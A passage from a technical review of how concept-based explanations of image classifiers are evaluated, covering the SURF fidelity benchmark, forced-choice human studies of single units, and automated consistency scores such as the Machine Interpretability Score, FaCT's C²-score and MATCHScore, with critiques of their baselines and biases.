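In the FACE study, Bhusal and colleagues independently criticised ICE and CRAFT for reconstructing activations without regard to what the classifier does with them. They measured fidelity by sending the rebuilt activations through the original network, so their measure doesn't use importances. With 25 concepts per class, CRAFT had an average KL divergence of 0.240, which by Pinsker's inequality means an average EMD of at most 0.35. SURF gave CRAFT an EMD of 0.878. The network, photographs and number of concepts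 differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that CRAFT's concepts retain more of the prediction than its SURF score suggests.

### Explaining one class and scoring all of them

Kumar and Ahuja give a different reason for the large errors. Most of the methods find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class, but SURF applies the concepts of every class to every test image. A photograph of a butterfly, for instance, also receives scores from concepts found in pictures of pianos and anchors. These concepts can't be expected to describe a butterfly's activations well.

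Such cases dominate the result. With 101 classes, only one of the 101 logits for each image comes from concepts found in images of the right class, and MAE weights all the logits equally. The sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns one set of concepts from all the classes. In this benchmark the set had 505 concepts, of which five could be active at once. Its lead may therefore come as much from being trained on all the classes as from how it represents concepts.

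Whether it is fair to score all the classes depends on what the explanation is for. A user who asks why the network chose "butterfly" rather than "dragonfly" needs to know how the picture affects both logits. Concepts that describe dragonflies well but give arbitrary scores to butterflies would mislead this user, so it is right that SURF penalises them. A user who only wants to know which visible features raise the butterfly logit doesn't need an accurate account of the piano logit. For that purpose, the benchmark doesn't show that ICE or CRAFT is unfaithful. Reporting the error separately for the image's own class, its closest competitors and all other classes would have shown how faithful the explanations are for each use.

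Kumar and Ahuja also point out that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full logit only by including a residual that has no interpretation, such as the term ūW in ICE's formula. SURF leaves this residual out because users never see it. This seems the right choice for measuring the explanation as people receive it, and it quantifies the information missing from the other methods' displays.

The benchmark's limit of five concepts doesn't treat all methods equally. In MCD and HU-MCD, a concept is a subspace with several directions, so five concepts can describe more of the activations than five single vectors. Kumar and Ahuja present this as an advantage of the two methods. By their own simplicity requirement it is also a drawback, because a person has to understand several directions as one concept, and SURF doesn't measure that drawback.

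### Adding more concepts

People struggle with long lists of concepts, so an explanation should have no more than it needs. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using SURF to choose the number of concepts, which previous researchers had set largely by convention (10 in ICE and 25 in CRAFT, for example). They repeated the object classification test with increasing numbers of concepts and looked for the point where the errors stopped falling.

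Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which gives a natural stopping point. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or worsened on at least one of the two errors.

In ICE's own test, by contrast, more concepts brought the surrogate closer to the network. The tests can disagree because extra concepts help NMF rebuild images of the class it was trained on, but don't necessarily improve the scores for images of other classes and won't correct importances that are on the wrong scale. A user who chose the number of concepts by ICE's fidelity would keep adding them, but would have little reason to when using SURF.

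Grobrügge and colleagues had reported that HU-MCD outperformed MCD on deletion and insertion. Measured with SURF, however, HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, and MCD overtook it as the number grew. Users are more likely to see short explanations, so HU-MCD may still be the better choice in practice.

### Perfect fidelity to the last layer

The explanation that scores perfectly on SURF has one concept per class, the direction that the final layer uses to recognise that class. This explanation would be of little use, because its prototype images for "police van" would probably just show whole police vans. Vielhaben and colleagues warned about the same uninformative explanation in connection with deletion tests. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF doesn't measure interpretability and that researchers should report it together with a test that does.

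SURF also covers only the last step of the network, which is the easiest part to analyse. For earlier layers, the relation between concepts and logits isn't linear, so even a correct explanation couldn't reproduce the output by a weighted sum. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge this limit and leave earlier layers to future work. SURF therefore doesn't cover CRAFT's sub-concepts, which come from an earlier layer.

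Good agreement on ordinary test images may not extend to unusual ones. The earlier version of the benchmark also tested 100 training images with small changes chosen to make the surrogate disagree with the network. With newly fitted weights, ICE's concepts had an average EMD of 0.095 on the original images and 0.727 on the altered ones. Such altered images are unlikely to arise by accident, but they matter if faithfulness requires agreement on every possible input.

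Requiring a simple surrogate assumes that people combine concepts by multiplying and adding, which nobody has shown. In Mutahar and Miller's user study, participants predicted the network's answers better from a decision tree than from a weighted list of concepts, so a weighted sum isn't necessarily the easiest calculation for people. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants only ticked the concepts they saw, and a program did the adding. A user may also rely on a single striking concept and ignore the rest.

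One alternative is to measure how well someone can predict the model's output from the explanation, without prescribing how they do it. *ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, automates this by replacing the human participant with a simulator and scoring the explanation by how well the simulator predicts the output. The score reflects how effectively the explanation communicates its concepts, which SURF does not measure. But it also reintroduces a problem that SURF avoids, because a capable simulator may find patterns in an explanation that a person would miss.

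Kumar and Ahuja ask researchers to adopt SURF as a standard, but work from 2026 still uses various measures. The ConEx study relied on deletion, insertion and FunnyBirds. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) changes regions of an image, records how the confidence in each concept responds, and trains XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees, to predict these responses. The accuracy of those predictions, called "surrogate fidelity", was generally higher for concepts that a medical segmentation model had outlined than for concepts from a vision-language model. This score concerns how concepts depend on the image, whereas SURF concerns how the output depends on concepts, so a high value on one doesn't imply a high value on the other.

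## Forced-choice experiments on single units, 2021 to 2024

SURF's surrogate multiplies concept scores by importances. To do the same, a person would first have to judge how strongly each concept is present in a new image. Several experiments published from 2021 on measured how well people can do this for single units. A unit here is one channel of a layer, averaged over all positions, which is equivalent to a concept vector with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Participants saw images that illustrate a unit and then chose which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing gives 50%, and researchers took higher scores as a sign of understanding. A control experiment published in 2026 showed that people can score above 50% without knowing what the unit responds to.

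### Photographs and synthetic images

One way to illustrate a unit is to synthesise an image called a feature visualisation. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Ideally, the image contains only what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a bird shows feathers, a beak and some sky at once. But the program needs extra constraints to keep the image from looking like noise, and these may distort what it shows.

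In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020; presented at a conference in 2021) tested whether feature visualisations help people more than photographs that activate the same unit. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other, nine that activate it very weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to pick the strongly activating one. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

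In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 units of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with feature visualisations, and close to 50% without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs than with feature visualisations, and gave correct answers almost four seconds sooner.

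A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without a technical background, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Participants scored 73% with photographs and 64% with feature visualisations when they saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. When they saw nine of each kind, they scored 91% and 72%.

Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the two test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network handles natural images, so a good explanation should prepare them for those. This reply is convincing for practical purposes, and the result supports using photographs as prototypes in ICE and CRAFT. But the result doesn't show that participants knew which part of a photograph the unit responds to, since they could also succeed by matching whole scenes.

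Interviews after the experiment raised a different doubt, because a few participants said they sometimes answered by exclusion. If one of the two test images clearly belonged with the weakly activating ones, they chose the other. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't explain how.

### Covering part of the image

Feature visualisations are supposed to show what causes a unit to activate. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens to the activation when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a second forced-choice task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

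The experimenters made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered about a sixth of each with a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, they should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

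The experiment had five groups of 50 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Four groups each saw nine strongly activating reference images of a different kind: feature visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square. The fifth group saw no references. This time no group saw weakly activating references. The questions covered 18 units of the network that Borowski and colleagues had used.

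The group without references scored 60%, and the other four groups scored 66% to 67%. Only the difference between having references and having none was significant. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored at most six points higher than the crowd participants, so inattention can't explain the low scores.

The fifth group scored 60% without any information about the unit because the photographs themselves contain clues. Covering the main object, for example, is likely to matter more than covering the sky. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was a rule based only on how much the pixels under the square varied. A score of 67% with reference images was therefore about seven points better than what people could guess without them. Without the fifth group for comparison, the images would have seemed to add 17 points,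 the difference between 67% and chance.

The online setting didn't explain why photographs had lost their advantage over feature visualisations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original task on Mechanical Turk with 260 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with feature visualisations. People evidently learn from photographs which kind of picture activates a unit, but not much about which part of it matters. Even blurring all but the most important square of the reference images brought no clear improvement. This is discouraging for concept explanations, which rely on a highlighted region to show users where to look.

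However, some questions may have been nearly impossible. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover a small or elongated pattern, the two squares could overlap, and for some photographs the two positions made little difference to the activation. Participants did better when this difference was larger. Scores also varied greatly among the 18 units, which are a small sample.

The task also used the kind of artificial patch that causes problems in deletion tests. Zimmermann and colleagues checked its effect by comparing the network's five most likely classes before and after covering, and report that the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. The patches therefore probably did not disturb the network drastically, but an overlap in the top five classes is weak evidence about the activation of a single unit in an earlier layer.

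Each participant saw only one kind of reference image, so other researchers could test further kinds without repeating the whole experiment. Fel and colleagues later used the occlusion task with 174 participants to compare feature visualisation methods, including their own, MACO.

### Nine networks and 767 units

Both studies had examined a single network from 2014. Networks had since become much larger, and there were reasons to expect their units to be easier to interpret. A network with more units has less need to use one unit for several purposes, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people.

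Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this expectation on nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million images from the web. The nine networks included CNNs, vision transformers and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

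The researchers returned to the original task, with references from both ends of the unit's range. They chose 84 units at random for each network, and 30 people judged each unit. The whole study covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 participants. Only 76,000 of these passed the quality checks, which included practice questions, obvious catch questions and time limits. None of the checks used accuracy on the actual questions, so they avoid the bias that the exclusion rule introduced into the ICE study.

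With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. They scored at least as high on GoogLeNet as on the much larger and more accurate networks, and slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did for all seven networks tested with both. The researchers left the transformers out of that comparison because they found no sound way to make feature visualisations for them.

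Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that matter in practice, so their result is good evidence against a large improvement in raw scores, but not a small one. Size and training data also varied together with other design features across the nine networks, so the study can't separate these effects very precisely.

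They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking test images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very ends of its range. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with feature visualisations, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so participants understood only a small part of what the unit responds to.

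This confirms the worry that prototypes, the top few images, may not represent the hundreds that follow. In 15 units of GoogLeNet, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the number of images declined smoothly towards the top. They found no separate group of top images with its own meaning, which would have made the harder task unfair. The ICE study had drawn its test photographs from the top 10% for a concept, a more demanding choice than the extremes used here.

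The task is too expensive for testing entire networks, since covering all the units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues published their data to help others develop automated measures, and a later version of the task replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity.

### Single neurons and learned directions

All these experiments assume that a single unit is a sensible thing to explain. If a network represents more features than it has units, as the theory behind sparse autoencoders holds, several unrelated features have to share a unit. People may then fail to understand the unit even if each feature is clear on its own. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it by noting that participants did better than chance.

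Julien Colin, who had led the usefulness test with huskies and wolves, examined the assumption with several co-authors in *Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability* (2024). They used a similar task on CNNs to compare single neurons with directions from a learned dictionary, the kind of concept vector that the methods in earlier sections produce. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) interprets the comparison as showing that testing single neurons can hide differences between networks, because features share neurons more in some networks than in others.

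The similar scores of the nine networks may therefore partly reflect the choice of units. One network could have clearer features than another but score no higher because more of those features overlap in each unit. The 2023 result applies to single units, and extending it to concepts found by NMF or sparse autoencoders would require testing them.

### Right answers without understanding

Colin and colleagues also questioned the task itself. In one of their examples, the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the two test images. A participant can rule out the corn and choose the other image without knowing what the unit responds to.

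To measure how much this helps, they repeated the 2023 task for two of its networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%.

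For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 questions (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 questions (51.3% to 55.9%). Both are significantly above 50%, and they differ clearly from each other.

Borowski and colleagues' control group hadn't revealed the problem because it saw no reference images, neither the strongly activating ones nor the weakly activating ones that make exclusion possible. The new control removed only the strongly activating images.

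Knowing what a unit does not respond to is arguably knowledge about the unit, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what activates it. This is particularly true in networks that use ReLU, where it often makes no difference to later layers whether a value is slightly or strongly negative. Participants who recognise the pattern at the bottom of the range may have recognised something the network discards.

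### Correcting the scores

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The last row of the table shows a different correction.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
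| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtraction puts the network with the higher baseline at a disadvantage, because it has less room to improve. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. Suppose that participants understand the unit in a share u of the questions and always answer those correctly, while in the rest they do as well as people with uninformative references, who score b. Their accuracy is then

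accuracy = u + (1 − u) · b, so u = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The formula also rests on an assumption that may not hold, because the questions people can solve by exclusion may be the same ones they would understand anyway. But subtraction is no better justified, and the ranking of the two networks depends on which correction is used.

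Chance could also explain the reversal. All four percentages come from samples. After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, but with about 2,500 responses per network in the 2023 study, the margin of error for this lead is about 3.7 points. The true margin is probably larger, because this calculation treats responses as independent, although the same people and units appear many times. Colin and colleagues are right that raw scores can't rank the networks, but their correction doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

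The uninformative references may also have changed how participants approached the task. People who find nothing in common among nine images have a strong reason to study the other nine, which people with clear references may never need. The baseline measures how well people do by exclusion when they have little other information, and exclusion may have contributed less than that to the original scores.

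### Which conclusions remain

Participants in the 2023 study learned something from the references, since 83% and 80% are far above even the corrected baselines. But the gain over those baselines is smaller than the gain over 50%, especially for ResNet-50, where it is 23 points instead of 33.

The advantage of photographs over feature visualisations in the original task also remains valid. Borowski and colleagues found it even when they showed only a strongly activating image, with no weakly activating references to exclude by. Exclusion might account for part of the advantage in the original task if weakly activating photographs are easier to recognise than their synthetic counterparts. The occlusion experiment is also unaffected, because it showed no weakly activating references and measured its own baseline of 60%.

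The drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile is harder to interpret. Less extreme test images make it harder to recognise what activates a unit, but they also make it harder to rule out the wrong answer, which may explain some of the drop. Either way, people could not apply what they had learned from the extremes to more ordinary images.

The comparison between networks is the least secure of the earlier conclusions. The baselines of the two networks tested, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, differ by 6.4 points, about twice the gap between their raw scores. After both corrections, the results for this pair still support the claim that networks hardly differ, but not the suggestion that the newest networks are less interpretable than older ones. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks, so whether scale makes units clearer remains an open question.

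Participants can also answer by elimination in the matching tasks of the ICE, HU-MCD and ConEx studies. A participant who can rule out three of the five rows will be right half the time by guessing between the other two, although the nominal chance level is 20%. None of those studies included a group with uninformative prototypes for the target concept. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by asking participants to point to a feature or describe it, so there were no options to eliminate.

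## FaCT (2025) and other scores of concept consistency without human judges

Even the forced-choice study of nine networks covered only 767 units, but a single sparse autoencoder can return over 16,000 concepts for one layer. Researchers have therefore developed scores that a program can compute. Each score needs a rule for deciding when two images show the same pattern, and this rule usually comes from another neural network.

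Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple predictors of how well people understood a unit in that 2023 study: the local contrast in the unit's activation maps and how rarely the unit activates. Neither had a meaningful relation to people's understanding.

### Simulated participants

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a program instead of human judges for the forced-choice test. The program compares both new images with the nine references that activate the unit strongly, and picks the image with the closest match to any of them. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the feature maps that a CNN produces for two images.

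Klindt and colleagues then checked how often the program chose the same image as the participants of the 2023 study. The agreement, measured as an AUC where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached at most 0.71 and was good only in the earlier layers of a ResNet50. They therefore applied their method only to an early layer, whereas ICE and CRAFT explain late layers.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much closer to human answers. They replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. Their program also uses the weakly activating references. Let q₊ and q₋ be the strongly and weakly activating new images, E₊ and E₋ the two sets of references, and s the average similarity between an image and a set. The probability of a correct choice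 is

p = σ([(s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)) − (s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋))] / α)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 questions about the same unit. The only number fitted to human answers is α = 0.16, for which 5% of the units were enough. (The paper prints α as a multiplier, but then no unit could score above 0.66, and the reported scores go up to 0.99.)

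The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across network averages. Because the human results contain some noise, even a perfect metric would have reached only about 0.82 across units.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions about units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people took the forced-choice test on them. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85, though sampling only extremes tends to raise a correlation. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

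However, a program that imitates the human test also imitates its flaw, which is that participants can succeed by exclusion. Regrouping the terms in the formula makes this visible:

[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The second bracket involves only the weakly activating references. Suppose the similarities to the strong references are 0.5 for q₊ and 0.4 for q₋, and the similarities to the weak references are 0.2 for q₊ and 0.5 for q₋. The brackets are then 0.1 and 0.3, and p is 0.92. If the strong references were uninformative, the first bracket would be zero, but p would still be 0.87. The ranking of the 835 networks may therefore partly reflect how recognisable their weakly activating images are.

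### One thing or several

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured whether a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one kind of thing. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and took their measure of similarity from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. If a_n is the neuron's activation for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s_nm is the similarity of images n and m, then

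MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

over all pairs of different images. (The paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a neuron that responds to few images would then always score close to zero.) Suppose a neuron responds to two parrots with activations of 1 and 0.5 and to a ruler with 0.2. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is 0.43/0.8, or about 0.54.

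The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best sparse autoencoder neurons reached 1.00. A neuron that responded to only two nearly identical photographs would also score 1.00, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Very sparse autoencoders scored highest overall but lost the most information. With one active neuron per image, the autoencoder reproduced 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for 50 active neurons.

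To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of 16 images, each from one neuron, and asked which "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases when all score differences from 0 to 0.9 are weighted equally. Agreement was 55.7%, barely above chance, for neurons whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% for differences above 0.8. The score can therefore separate very clear neurons from very mixed ones, but it can't rank neurons of similar quality.

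The question also closely resembled the score's definition, since both concern the similarity of whole images. A neuron for wheels might respond to trucks, prams and bicycles, and score poorly even though anyone who saw the wheels highlighted would understand it. A concept illustrated by close-ups of a koala scores very well. The score therefore favours concepts that cover a whole object or scene, which explain little about how the network recognises it.

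### FaCT: a network that predicts from its concepts

A score that compares only the relevant parts of images requires the location of each concept. Most methods estimate this by enlarging a coarse grid of concept scores. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a classifier that allows one to calculate each concept's location exactly, along with its contribution to the logit.

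FaCT starts from a B-cos network. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights, adds constants and applies ReLU. A B-cos layer has no constants. For each weight vector w, which always has length 1, it computes

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

so the output is largest when x points in the same direction as w. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, and the output is a weighted sum of the input values. A series of such layers is again a weighted sum. With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The first input value contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

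FaCT adds a sparse autoencoder to this network and passes only the reconstructed feature map to the remaining layers, a step Zhang and colleagues had suggested for ICE when they proposed using the approximate model itself. Every logit is therefore a sum of concept contributions, with no residual. The autoencoder has no constants either, and its ReLU only multiplies values by 0 or 1, so each concept score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Displayed as an image, these pixel contributions show the concept in the input.

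In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". In another, FaCT misclassifies a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs contribute to both the basketball and volleyball logits, which helps explain the error. CRAFT finds concepts separately for each class, so its explanations of the two logits each include a floor concept but don't show that the two concepts are related.

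The contributions are exact in that they add up to the output, but they don't measure how much the output would change without a concept. If the first input value in the example fell to zero, the cosine would fall to 0.8 and the output to 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. That is a drop of 2.44, although the value's contribution was 1.8.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test on 400 images, using the same concepts with different importance measures. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than ordering them by Sobol indices or gradients. However, having thousands of concepts limited the researchers to 4 sampling rounds instead of CRAFT's 32, which put Sobol indices at a disadvantage. Even 4 rounds required over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

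In the early layers, deleting only a few concepts, all active in every image, made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which an autoencoder without constants cannot store elsewhere. An exact account of the logit must include them, but they give a user no information about a particular photograph. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, ranking the others by contribution still gave the best deletion order.

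FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below that of the B-cos network without the autoencoder, a loss similar to that from using ICE's surrogate. But FaCT explains only itself, so it can't be used to explain an existing ResNet50.

### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also introduced the C²-score, which measures consistency using only the part of the image where a concept occurs. DINOv2 supplies a feature vector for every pixel, with the help of a second network that increases the resolution. For each image I, the score averages these vectors, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. Call the result e_I, and let S_I be the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image I. Then

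consistency = Σ S_I S_J cos(e_I, e_J)

over all pairs of different images. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept, which highlights random regions.

The random concept matters because images of the same class already resemble one another. Its consistency was 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but averaged 0.40 within single classes. Without the correction, CRAFT's class-specific concepts would score highly just for staying within one class.

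However, subtraction overcorrects at the top of the scale. A class-specific concept can score at most about 0.6, while a concept shared across classes can reach nearly 1. Dividing by the possible gain, as with the forced-choice baselines, would treat both kinds of concept more evenly.

On the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, while the individual channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09. Both kinds of concept are shared across classes, so this comparison is sound. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but part of that lead may come from the subtraction and part from the pictures. CRAFT's enlarged grid includes more of a concept's surroundings than FaCT's pixel contributions do. The two methods also explained different networks.

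### What 38 volunteers saw in FaCT's concepts

In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 B-cos channels. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most. Participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels. However, channels are a weak baseline, since single channels often respond to several unrelated things, and the study didn't include CRAFT or any other concept method. Participants only gave ratings and didn't have to match or name anything. In the ICE study, such ratings hardly differed between clear and unclear concepts.

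A different group of participants rated each FaCT concept without highlighting. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. For a concept that responds to upward curves, the gain was 2.5 points, which makes sense because the curves would be hard to guess from whole photographs. However, the chart of these gains covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. With about four people per group, some of those low ratings were due to chance, and a second group would probably have rated the same concepts higher even without highlighting.

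To check the C²-score, the researchers compared it with each participant's ratings of late-layer concepts. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. This is good agreement for individual raters, but the comparison covers only late layers, where DINOv2's ability to represent objects is most useful.

### Matching concepts to labels that people wrote

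*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses existing human labels of what each image contains, such as the 312 attributes of the bird photographs in CUB, instead of a similarity measure. Two images count as showing the same pattern if they have the same label. The study's score, MATCHScore, measures how well the images that activate a concept coincide with the images that carry a label.

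It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of activating images that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that activate the concept):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 birds have a striped belly, and one concept responds to 50 of them and to nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A second concept responds to the other 50 and to 10 unrelated birds. Together, the two concepts have a precision of 100/110 and a recall of 1, which raises F1 to 0.95. The method therefore looks for small groups of concepts, adding the one that best covers the images not yet covered.

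An image counts for the group if any concept in the group is active. This rule works when the autoencoder has split a label into concepts for different cases. It doesn't suit the paper's own example of one concept for stripes and another for the belly, because that pair would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies.

A label can also match a concept by coincidence. For example, a concept that responds to branches could be matched to "striped" if striped birds usually sit on branches. To test this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one object from a scene, and kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If a belly changes from plain to striped, the concepts matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers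 rejected about 11% because of imperfect edits.

With one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to about 2,000 concepts, but responded less reliably to the edits. In the scenes, how well an autoencoder matched the labels was almost unrelated to how reliably it responded to edits. A good match with labels is therefore weak evidence that a concept represents the attribute.

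The score uses labels in place of participants' judgments, so it is limited to what annotators chose to label. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to this and give examples of clear concepts, such as a ship's mast, that a standard dataset of labelled parts doesn't cover. A low score may therefore reflect missing labels rather than an unclear concept.

### Generating more of a concept

Prototype images show what photographs of a concept have in common, but not what changes as the concept gets stronger. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) connects a classifier's concept scores to an image generator, so a user can increase one score, leave the others alone and see how the picture changes. For one concept, a bird's red eye grows larger.

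Their consistency score measures whether such changes are similar across images. For each concept, they generate one set of images with the concept at twice its highest observed value and another with it at zero. They train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart and report its accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%. The table compares their method, VisCoIN, with two earlier networks that also predict from learned concepts.

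| | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.5% | 82.6% | 57.0% |
| Birds | 85.0% | 72.6% | 55.6% |
| Cars | 82.7% | 70.0% | 54.9% |

Here "the same pattern" means any change a classifier can learn to detect, even if it consists of several things. Parekh and colleagues found a concept that made people in the pictures both squint and grow a beard. Such a concept can get a perfect score because the two changes always appear together. The second classifier also uses features from the network being explained, so it may detect differences that people can't see. The researchers named the concepts themselves after looking at the pictures, and the consistency score isn't based on human ratings.

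### The judging model's idea of similarity

DINOv2, DreamSim and LPIPS all learned from images, and each may rate two pictures as similar based on features that people don't use. Klindt and colleagues compared k-means directions with single neurons under three definitions of similarity, and found that the directions' advantage depended on the definition. It was largest when similarity meant the same average colour, smaller when it meant LPIPS, and smallest when it meant the same category.

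Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a more direct problem while building the C²-score. The network that increased DINOv2's resolution made the features of all pixels somewhat similar, so a point on a broom resembled points in pictures without a broom. Subtracting the average feature vector largely removed the effect. They noticed the problem by inspecting the similarities by eye, but less obvious errors could easily remain. They acknowledge that DINOv2's limits in evaluating different kinds of concepts are still unknown.

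The risk is greatest when the scoring model resembles the network being tested. Suppose someone used DINOv2 to score concepts found in DINOv2. If every prototype's feature vector has length 1 and a component of 0.8 along the concept vector, the prototypes will have an average similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they have nothing else in common. They would get this score whether or not people could see a pattern in them. The effect should be weaker between different networks, but it won't disappear if they learned similar features. A comparison of several networks could then favour the one most like the scoring model.

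The 2026 annotation study found that the monosemanticity score, averaged over all concepts, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from an untrained one or from purely random activations. Random activations contain no pattern, so their score must come from what the images already have in common. The researchers note that the score was designed for single neurons rather than whole autoencoders, but it also lacks the random baseline that the C²-score subtracts. MATCHScore was clearly lower for the untrained and random versions, and the score based on edited images fell almost to zero.

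Passing this test doesn't rule out a bias towards the judging model's own features, because random activations don't share those features. Only human ratings can settle whether the bias exists, ideally ratings of concepts on which two different judging models disagree. These checks will matter more if researchers train networks to score highly, as Zimmermann and colleagues hope to do, because the correlation of 0.80 comes from networks that nobody had optimised for the score. Training could raise the score by making units clearer to people, or by making their images more similar by DreamSim's measure but not to people.

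## Pointing and describing: a 2026 comparison of six vision transformers

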